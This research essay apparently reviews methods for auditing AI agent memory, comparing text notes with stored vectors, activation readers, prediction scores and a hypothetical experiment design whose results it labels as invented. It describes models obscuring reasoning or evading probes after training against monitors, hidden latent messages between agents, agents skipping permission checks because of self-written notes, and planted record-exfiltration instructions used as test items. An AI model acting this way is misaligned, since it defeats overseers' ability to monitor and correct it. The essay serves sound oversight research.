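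The readers did affect the observer's answers. The NLA reversed Opus's answer on about 13% of the claims, usually from "this edit matters" to "it has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. If "matters" counts as a flag, the hit rate fell by 10 points and the false-alarm rate by 7, so $d'$ barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21, while the criterion rose from about 0 to 0.27. The NLA made Opus less likely to say that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which edits did.

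The NLA's descriptions improved some individual predictions and worsened others. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of machine-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. From the transcript alone, Opus estimated a 25% probability that Gemma would give the same explanation if shown only the snippet. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. Opus raised its estimate to 72%, and Gemma did give the same explanation.

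In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a live-streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would affect the lookup from 56% to 32%, but the change stopped Gemma from looking up xqc.

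The readers' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A model judge checked 479 true claims and found only 3 for which the output explicitly linked the feature to the behaviour as its cause. Weaker hints of this link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding those hints to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by 0.001, so they contained almost no useful information that the observer couldn't already see.

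### Causes that the transcript already shows

Readers of the same kinds have helped in auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the difference. Narrow training that implants a behaviour tends to leave content in the activations that didn't come from the prompt. To find a model's secret word, an auditor can list the concepts active at the start of its reply and pick out any that are absent from the conversation. A natural behaviour more often depends on something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, which an observer can also see in the transcript. The observer still needs to know whether that feature causes the behaviour.

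With vector memory, as in the auditing games, a reader could give the auditor information that isn't in the transcript. If the assistant's only record of the allergy is a stored vector, "penicillin" appears nowhere in the current conversation. This is a reason to expect readers to help more than Karvonen and colleagues found. But the auditor would still have to judge whether the assistant will act on the allergy, and the readers barely helped with that kind of question.

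The test has other limits. The observers could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the best achievable score, since some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. All three readers work from activations, but the missing causal links may be in the model's weights, or in activations where current readers can't detect them. Every behaviour in the test had a cause that a clean edit to the prompt could isolate. Overseers most want readers to answer questions for which no such edit exists, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour.

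Supporters of readers often defend them as a source of ideas that people can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on the four case studies published with the original NLA, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were both trained before the NLA paper was published. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For the switch to Russian, Opus 4.1's first guess was the badly translated training data in 9 of 10 attempts. The NLA led people to the right answer in that case, but they could probably have reached it by asking a chatbot. Readers may be more useful for scanning thousands of transcripts for something odd, which this comparison did not test.

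### A memory entry and a houseplant

When a model's memory is text, an experimenter can change it without changing the prompt. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, did this with an agent that answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The agent's search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, in an order that varied between runs. One of the ten made a false or conspiratorial claim. The memory was a single sentence about the user, which the software placed in a hidden message before the question, with no instruction on how to use it.

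Six models answered five questions ten times under each of ten conditions, for 3,000 answers. In one condition the models had no memory, and in another they had an irrelevant one, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." Hagar compared each answer with one that the same model gave to the same question without a memory, with the articles in the same order.

| Memory entry | What Hagar measured | Average change |
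|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among the first three sources cited | +33.0 points |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |
| Is a Republican | Political balance of the first three sources, from −1 (left) to +1 (right) | +0.125 |
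| Is a Democrat | Same | −0.035, possibly chance |
| Keeps a houseplant | All of these outcomes | No detectable change |

Hagar did not ask anyone to predict these results, but the same design could be used for a prediction test. An experimenter could show auditors the question, the search results and the memory entry, ask whether the entry would make the agent more likely to cite a given publisher, and check their answers against the measured change. For the hospital's assistant, the experimenter would add "The user is allergic to penicillin" to some copies of the memory and the houseplant entry to others, ask the assistant about an infected tooth with each copy, and count how often it suggests amoxicillin.

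The houseplant entry tests whether merely having a memory changes the agent's behaviour. In a prediction test, it could also be used to identify auditors who assume that every entry matters. The effects of the occupation entries would be harder to predict. In some runs Hagar told the agent that the user was a college professor, and in others a real estate broker, because professors in the US lean Democratic and real estate agents lean Republican. Neither entry had a statistically significant effect, so an auditor who expected the agent to infer the user's politics would have raised a false alarm.

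The choice of control can affect the answer key. When Hagar compared the Democrat entry with no memory, its effect could have been chance, but compared with the houseplant entry, the effect was −0.05, with an interval that excluded zero.

An auditor would also have to know how the particular model responds to a memory entry. With the entry about distrusting the media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 26% to 20%, a drop that could be due to chance, and OpenAI's three models never cited the article. An auditor who understood the entry perfectly could still make the wrong forecast for most of these models.

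The thresholds that Karvonen and colleagues used would turn some of these results into clear test items. A memory entry stating a preference for a right-leaning publisher raised how often that publisher appeared among GPT-6.1 Sol's first three sources from 24% to 78%, so a claim that the entry matters would count as true. The same claim would count as false for Opus 5.5 with a left-leaning publisher, where the entry changed citations by only 12 points. The average effects of 33 to 39 points would fall between the thresholds and be excluded. Ten answers per question are too few for items about single questions, because a rate of 50% measured from ten answers could be off by about 30 points either way.

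Hagar's agent received its one-sentence memory every time. If a system has forty thousand notes, an auditor would also have to predict whether it will retrieve the penicillin note.

### Soft prompts

Some of the best evidence on predicting behaviour from vectors comes from soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short series of soft tokens that researchers train to make a model perform a task, such as sorting news articles by topic. They place it in front of each input, and the model receives it much as it receives MEMORILLA's soft tokens. But a soft prompt stores a task rather than facts about a user, and it stays the same for every input. Because researchers know the task, they can check whether a reading of the vectors matches what the vectors make the model do.

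The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) puts forward the hypothesis that this reading can be almost completely arbitrary. Let $p^*$ be the best soft prompt for a task and $\ell$ the model's error on it. For any text of the same length, there should be a soft prompt $\tilde{p}$ whose nearest words spell out that text and which satisfies

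$$\left|\ell(\tilde{p}) - \ell(p^*)\right| < \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. In other words, vectors that work almost perfectly for sorting news could read as a recipe. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, report that earlier work did find effective soft prompts whose nearest words were irrelevant or contradicted the task. If the same holds for memory, a vector whose nearest words were "no known allergies" might still make the assistant avoid penicillin.

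Ramati and colleagues use the model to interpret the vectors instead. Their method, InSPEcT, first runs the model on the soft prompt and saves the hidden states at one layer. It then gives the model a list of example task descriptions followed by placeholders, and replaces the placeholders' hidden states with the saved ones. The model continues the list, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task. For a prompt trained to sort news, one description was "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics", which has all four correct categories and one extra. Descriptions were generally more accurate for soft prompts that performed better.

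They also tested whether InSPEcT could detect unwanted habits. They trained soft prompts on pairs of sentences to decide whether the second followed from the first. The dataset contains accidental patterns, such as "outside" appearing unusually often in pairs where the second sentence follows. When InSPEcT's output contained such words, the model tended to predict the associated answer too often. When it did not, the average bias was about zero. This comes close to forecasting a fault from vectors alone, but the evidence is a correlation across soft prompts at different stages of training. Longer training might have made the prompts both more biased and easier to describe.

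Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into written instructions. They then gave each written instruction, without the soft prompt, to an ordinary copy of the model and measured how well it did the task. On tasks that were not in the translator's training data, the soft prompts scored 0.70 on ROUGE-L and the translations scored 0.22. The translations therefore achieved about 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

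The correct, human-written task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, and a quarter of the translations did at least as well as the correct description, so the 32% figure does not mean that the translator recovered a third of the content. Most of the loss probably comes from replacing a trained prompt with an untrained instruction. The figure also somewhat overstates the translator's performance, because the researchers generated ten translations for each task and kept the one that worked best on its training examples.

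Some translations were fluent and completely wrong. One soft prompt made the model rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, but the translator said it sorted sentences into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. Kongsomjit and colleagues also note that their translator learned to state what a task is, not how the soft prompt makes the model solve it. An auditor could learn that a vector makes the assistant choose antibiotics without learning that the assistant ignores allergies when choosing them.

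The same substitution could work on a stored memory. An experimenter would replace the vector with the reader's description and check whether the assistant still avoids amoxicillin. If it does, the description captured enough to produce that behaviour, though a person reading it might still fail to predict it.

### Objections to prediction scores

The extra material may contain the answer. If an explanation ends with "so I would not suggest amoxicillin", the observer only has to copy it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) checks for this by asking whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the input. It then calculates the uplift separately for items that leak the answer and items that don't, and gives the two results equal weight:

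$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaked}} + \Delta_{\text{not leaked}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 items leak and have an uplift of 50 points, while the other 20 have an uplift of 10. The plain average is 42 points and the adjusted score is 30. The paper does not treat a leak as a fault in itself, which seems right for memory. A note that reads "Never suggest penicillins to this user" leaks the answer, but it is also what an overseer would hope to find. A memory test should still report the two groups separately, because only the items that don't leak can show that auditors can work out consequences that aren't written in the note.

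Observers can also score well because the behaviour is easy to guess. Subtracting the baseline removes this credit, but a high baseline leaves little room for a gain. NSG corrects for the lack of room but becomes unstable when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 95%, one extra point of accuracy gives an NSG of 20%. Including enough hard items is safer. On a version of Qwen3-8B that reasoned before answering, the transcript-only baseline was 0.87, so Karvonen and colleagues looked separately at claims the observer had given a probability between 25% and 75%. The baseline on those was 0.78, which left enough room for a useful reader to improve the score.

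Some behaviour is too random for anyone to predict perfectly. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions repeatedly, then calculated the score an observer would get by always predicting each model's most likely answer. This score, the highest possible NSG, was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations had scored about 35% for both models, so randomness accounted for only part of the shortfall.

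Experimenters can change the result by choosing different follow-up questions. In the study with volunteers, Hong and Roth found that accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% for questions that overturned an assumption to 82% for questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some". Mayne and colleagues point out that a follow-up may test knowledge that the explanation was never meant to provide. If a model reasons that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, an observer can't tell whether it thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. They use real records, which avoids strange or impossible cases but suits tabular data better than conversations. For an assistant's memory, the nearest equivalent would be a sample of real user requests, which the experimenter should choose before looking at any results.

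The uplift also depends on the observer's skill. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five observers of different strength. The explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest. The strongest already predicted well from the transcript, and they lost accuracy by trusting specific claims that were often wrong. A hospital should therefore test a memory reader with its own doctors rather than laypeople.

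Practice at predicting one particular model may help more than any reader. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour, it learned to predict that behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. Llama 3.1 8B did just as well after training on the same claims about Qwen, so the improvement came from the examples, not from any special access Qwen had to itself. Human auditors might also improve if they saw the results of their past forecasts.

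The most basic objection is that an overseer who has the model can just run it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and treat their test as a stand-in for questions that running the model can't answer. Running the model with and without a single memory entry is clearly better than asking anyone to predict the result, but doing this for a whole store is impractical. Removing each of the hospital's forty thousand notes in turn and collecting 30 answers each time would require 1.2 million answers for one question about one patient, and would still miss any harm that depends on two notes together. An auditor who can read the notes could choose a few dozen to test and think of requests that nobody has made yet.

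## Testing text and vector memory side by side

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that stores the same content as text and as vectors and measures how well people can audit each. Existing detection, reconstruction and prediction scores come from different systems, contents and auditors, so comparing a score for text with a score for vectors reveals little about the formats. In a fair comparison, both memories would come from the same source material and be about equally useful to the same model. Equally skilled auditors would answer the same questions about each, with the same time limit.

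### How near existing work comes

Researchers who build memory systems usually compare formats by how well the model performs. Feng and colleagues gave ElasticMem and rival vector systems the same source information and training tasks, then measured task success and the number of tokens used. The text systems in their comparison sometimes started from different material. In a simulated household, the vector systems used skill cards written by Gemini, while the text systems built their memories from raw records of past attempts.

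*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) compared text summaries and vector memories of the same documents at matched memory budgets. Text did better when the answer appeared word for word in the document or depended on one piece of evidence. Vectors were more competitive when the model had to reword or combine evidence. *MaSRead* (2026), which studies how to retrieve stored vectors when the source text is no longer available, calls for a matched comparison with text but leaves it to future work. It proposes measuring storage, cost, accuracy and speed, but not whether anyone can read the memories.

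The closest comparison that includes auditors concerns a model's reasoning rather than its stored memory, and the auditors were software. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) used versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, that either wrote out their reasoning or carried it out in a few vectors. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and recorded whether it changed the model's answer. A monitor then had to detect whether the answer had changed, using only the response to the question with the hint.

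On maths problems, written reasoning helped monitors because it often contradicted the answer. When the hint had changed the answer, the answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when it had not. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible support for almost any answer. The equivalent figures were 26% and 7%, and written reasoning gave monitors no advantage. When the researchers swapped in reasoning from another question to force a mismatch, the monitor's average area under the curve rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

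Ferreira and colleagues also tested the monitors on new datasets. The table compares written reasoning with CODI, one of their two methods for reasoning in vectors. The text monitor read CODI's vectors through a tool that turns each one into words from the model's vocabulary. The probe read the activations at the model's answer.

| Monitor | New maths problems: written | New maths problems: vectors | New everyday questions: written | New everyday questions: vectors |
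|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The type of question made more difference than the format. The gap between formats was wider for the other vector method on the new everyday questions, where its probe scored only 0.53. The models also differed in ability. After being trained to rely on hints, the version with written reasoning solved 59.5% of the original maths problems without a hint, and CODI solved 54.4%. Both monitors in the table were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect, which a person opening an unfamiliar memory would not have.

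### One text, two strengths of auditor

Bazzani and Mossing compared a text with descriptions of the activations it produced. They had Qwen3-8B guess three attributes that a writer may reveal without stating: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an English essay's writer. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B guessed each attribute once from the document and once from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations as it read the document. They repeated the test with 32 wordings of the question.

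With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it had the descriptions, so its activations apparently contained clues that it couldn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from either source, so the descriptions had less room to improve the accuracy of an auditor that capable.

An experiment could therefore favour text or vectors depending on who the auditors are. Similarly, the explanations that Karvonen and colleagues tested helped only the weaker observers. An experienced language teacher might recognise a Korean speaker's English from the essay, while most people would need the description. Nobody has tested whether people are weak or strong observers of an agent's memory, and the answer probably varies with the subject.

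The comparison also placed no limit on reading time. Qwen3-8B received eight descriptions for each of four to eight positions in a document, or 32 to 64 in total. At the maximum length of 150 tokens each, 64 descriptions come to roughly 7,000 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read, while the original blog post might take two minutes.

### Swapping in another memory

Before testing auditors on a memory, an experimenter should check that the model uses what the memory contains. A model might do better with stored vectors only because extra vectors change how it runs, regardless of what they contain.

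Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate these possibilities for vectors that one model passes to another. They run the receiving model with the right message, with no message, and with a message that the sender produced for a different question. If $U$ is the receiver's accuracy, the total effect of the message splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

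The first part is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of its content. With Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths, a message from another question lowered accuracy by 6.17 percentage points and the right content recovered 5.17, for a total effect of −1.00 points. On harder maths, the right message raised accuracy by 15.00 points, but a message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.33, which leaves 6.67 points for the content. These tests were small, with 100 and 60 problems, and the interval for the content effect on harder maths ran from 0.42 to 12.50 points.

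*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) ran a larger version of this comparison on three published systems that pass key-value caches between models. In one test, only the sender saw a list of made-up names and code words, and the receiver answered a four-choice question about it. In another, the receiver answered medical exam questions that it could often solve alone. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) used models that write by repeatedly revising a draft. The two facts needed to answer a science question were split between the models.

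| System and task | Right message | Another question's message | Zeros or no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, private list | 100% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| KVComm, private list | 31.6% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| C2C, private list | 23.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% |
| LatentMAS, medical exam | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% |
| Diffusion models, science questions | 80.8% | 46.8% | 72.6% |

On the medical exam, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping in the cache for a different question lowered it by only 0.4. The swap is needed because the zeros result alone could easily be mistaken for proof that the receiver used the content. C2C also did much better with any proper cache than with zeros, but which question the cache came from made no detectable difference. With LatentMAS and the private list, by contrast, the wrong cache pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing,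 because about 64% of the receiver's answers followed the other question's list.

A more precise version changes a single fact. On artificial tasks, when Gazzaev and colleagues replaced the sender's fact, the receiver chose the answer matching the new fact 72.9% of the time with a small model and every time with a larger one. For a stored patient memory, the experimenter could change "penicillin" to "ibuprofen" in the source conversation, store it again, and check whether the assistant will now suggest amoxicillin.

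Text notes need the same check, because a person can read a note that the model doesn't use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested agents that learn from past attempts by keeping raw records, condensed lessons or both. In ReasoningBank, a system that stored only condensed lessons, removing the lessons made the agent less successful at tasks on websites, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons or strings of symbols had little effect. The agent seemed to benefit from having text in that place, whatever the text was.

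In two tests with questions that required several facts, another agent, ExpeL, answered 62% and 48% correctly with its normal memory. When symbols replaced the lessons in that memory, it scored 64% and 45%. It also scored 63% and 47% with irrelevant raw records, so the model probably knew enough to answer as well without any memory. Each figure comes from 100 questions, too few to rule out a difference of several points.

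Notes can also influence a model more than the conversation they came from. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a coding agent asked for permission before a minor operation, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking. The agent then wrote itself a note. The researchers put agents in simulated high-stakes situations and measured how often they acted without making a check they should have made. In all eight comparisons, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the notes affected this rate more than raw transcripts of the same interactions did.

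The two findings are compatible. General advice about websites may add little to what a model already does, while a note about permission directly concerns the behaviour the researchers measured. An experimenter therefore has to test whether notes matter by running the swap on the memory and requests that the auditors will see.

### A matched design

The design below is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and all of its results are invented.

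The experimenter writes several hundred patient histories, each a series of conversations with a hospital's assistant. Half contain a planted item, such as an instruction to send records to an outside address. The other half contain a harmless item of the same length and detail, such as an instruction to send an appointment reminder to the patient's own address. The experimenter puts the items in the conversations before either system stores anything, so both systems have the same chance to keep them.

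One system turns each history into notes, and the other turns it into vectors. The experimenter adjusts the length of the notes and the number of vectors until the assistant performs equally well with each. The questions have to depend on the history, or the assistant could perform equally well with both memories because it needs neither. The experimenter also runs the swap on both memories.

Showing that two conditions perform equally takes more than failing to find a significant difference. Cheng and colleagues set a margin of 2.8 points in advance and accepted two conditions as equivalent only if the data ruled out a larger gap in either direction. With 2,500 answers per condition, they could show equivalence for their Qwen models but not for Mistral-Nemo, even though its measured gaps were only about one point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how many questions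 such a comparison needs and how much it helps to collect several answers to each.

The experimenter then randomly assigns doctors to four groups. The first receives no memory, the second the notes, the third the vectors with a reader, and the fourth the full history. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) uses similar conditions for a model that reads an agent's memory. It also adds a condition that splits the full history into separate items, which shows whether a score changes merely because a conversation has become a list. A group with raw vectors would waste the doctors' time. *MemGen* (2025) forced its vector memory into words, and people could not read the resulting sequences.

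Every doctor has ten minutes per patient, including any time spent questioning the reader, and performs three tasks:

- say whether the memory contains an instruction that should not be there, and how confident they are
- fill in a form with ten facts about the patient
- predict how the assistant will respond to five new requests

To score the predictions, the experimenter runs the assistant repeatedly on each request. The assistant may behave differently with notes than with vectors, even if it performs equally well overall, so each group's predictions have to be scored against the version they predict. The groups shown no memory and the full history predict both versions, which provides a separate baseline for each version.

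### Three measures, three rankings

Suppose the results are as follows, and the groups that predict both versions do equally well on each.

| What the doctors had | Planted items found | Clean items flagged | Facts recovered | Behaviour predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10% | 10% | 5% | 65% |
| Notes | 80% | 10% | 50% | 72% |
| Vectors and a reader | 70% | 10% | 65% | 66% |
| Full history | 75% | 10% | 90% | 78% |

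For detection, the notes come first, then the full history, then the vectors. For recovering facts, the order is full history, vectors, notes. For predicting behaviour, it is full history, notes, vectors.

Auditors did better at detection with the notes than with the full history because they had only ten minutes per patient. A planted instruction is easier to spot on one page than in forty, provided the summary includes it. With an hour per patient, auditors would probably do best with the full history. The full history is therefore a useful reference, but not an upper limit on what an auditor can achieve in ten minutes.

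More facts could be recovered from the vectors than from the notes because the system that wrote the notes left out details, some of which the reader could still extract from the vectors. This matters for privacy, since anyone with the same reader could extract those details too.

Doctors given the vectors recovered more facts than those given the notes, but were worse at predicting what the assistant would do. Their predictions scored only 1 point higher than those of doctors given no memory, while predictions made with the notes scored 7 points higher. Swapping in another patient's vectors helps to explain why. If the swap changes the assistant's responses to these five requests, the vectors contain something relevant that the doctors or their reader missed. If it doesn't, the vectors contain nothing that would have helped the doctors predict those responses.

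Averaging the three scores would hide these differences, because the notes average 67.3% and the vectors 67.0%. A hospital that mainly wants to catch planted instructions should choose the notes. One that needs to reconstruct what an assistant knew about a patient after an accident might prefer the vectors, or might keep the full history.

### How many judgements it takes

The gap between finding 80% and 70% of planted items may look large, but chance could easily produce it in a small experiment. With 60 planted items per group, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +25 points. A standard formula gives the number of independent judgements needed in each group:

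$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true detection rates. For the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. The result is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.1^2} \approx 290$$

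These 290 judgements cover only planted items. If half of the memories are clean, each group must make 580 judgements, which take 97 hours at ten minutes each. Distinguishing 80% from 50% would take 36 planted items per group, while distinguishing 80% from 75% would take about 1,090. Detecting the invented gap in predictions, 72% against 66%, would take about 930 independent predictions per group.

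The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, as if a different doctor judged each memory. In practice, a careful doctor will do well on most memories and a hurried one will do badly, so ten judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's judgements are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with $\rho = 0.1$, where the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25.

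| Planted items per doctor | Judgements of planted items per group | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | 551 | 56 |
| 25 | 986 | 40 |

Having each doctor judge more memories soon stops helping. The experiment would still need at least 29 doctors per group however many memories each one judged, because $n\rho$ is 29. The similarity could also be much greater than 0.1. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), models ran 13 times on each coding task and the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so at the upper end 13 runs gave little more information than one.

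Reusing the same planted items causes a similar problem. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in language models' judgements, collected 8,387 scores but estimated that they held only as much information as about 870 independent ones, mainly because they covered 63 items. An experiment that tested hundreds of doctors on the same three planted instructions would mostly measure how easy those three are to find.

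The experimenter needs fewer doctors if each one audits some patients from notes and others from vectors, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. But the doctors might learn from the notes what the planted instructions look like and then recognise them in the reader's output. Using different kinds of planted item for the notes and the vectors would limit this.

If the experiment finds no difference, it may just have been too small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recommends using a pilot study to check whether the difference is large enough to detect at a reasonable cost, and reporting the smallest difference the full study could have found.

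### What could distort the comparison

A reader's own knowledge can inflate the score for vectors. Li and colleagues taught a model facts about invented people and had a reader answer questions from its activations. The reader identified the people's country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotypes their names suggested, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. With invented names and invented facts, the reader got every question wrong.

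A reader that had learned the invented facts itself got 12% to 45% of the questions right, depending on the topic, even when the model it was reading contained none of the answers. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would account for part of this. The facts in these tests came from training, so the zero score doesn't show that the reader would miss a fact stored in a vector. But a reader could easily guess that a patient with diabetes takes metformin. The experimenter should therefore assign the facts at random, so that patients with the same diagnosis and background differ in what the doctors have to find. Running the reader on another patient's vectors would show how much it still guesses.

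Even when the assistant performs equally well with both memories, they may also hold different content, such as more about allergies in the notes and more about family history in the vectors. The experimenter should therefore match performance separately for each type of fact. It also helps to find out where a fact was lost. *MemAudit* distinguishes a system that never stored the evidence from one that stored it but failed to retrieve it. If the planted instruction never reached the notes, a doctor who reports nothing suspicious has read them correctly. The experimenter should report detection both for all planted items and for those that each system was shown to have kept.

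Some planted items are easier to express in one format. An exact address or access code suits notes, while vectors might better preserve a patient's growing distrust of doctors over twenty conversations. Legibility also depends on how a system compresses its vectors. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over wider and wider stretches of text before describing them. A secret word became harder to recover, because its trace was strongest at one position and the averaging diluted it. Signs that the model had made something up were present throughout the made-up passage, so they became easier to detect until the stretch grew longer than the passage. An experiment should include both exact details and gradual changes and score them separately, because planting only access codes would make notes seem more legible, and planting only gradual changes might do the same for vectors.

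Finally, a score can stop measuring how easy a system is to audit once developers train systems to improve it. Suppose a developer rewards the notes system whenever auditors find a planted allergy. The system may learn to put every allergy under a heading at the top of the page, and auditors could then find 95% of planted allergies but no more planted instructions than before. Vector memory is vulnerable too. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor led models to obscure their written reasoning, and in which models evaded probes that read their activations. The experimenter should keep some planted items secret, replace them regularly, and use auditors and readers that played no part in training. If a system has become easier to audit, auditors should also do better on kinds of planted item that its developers have never seen.
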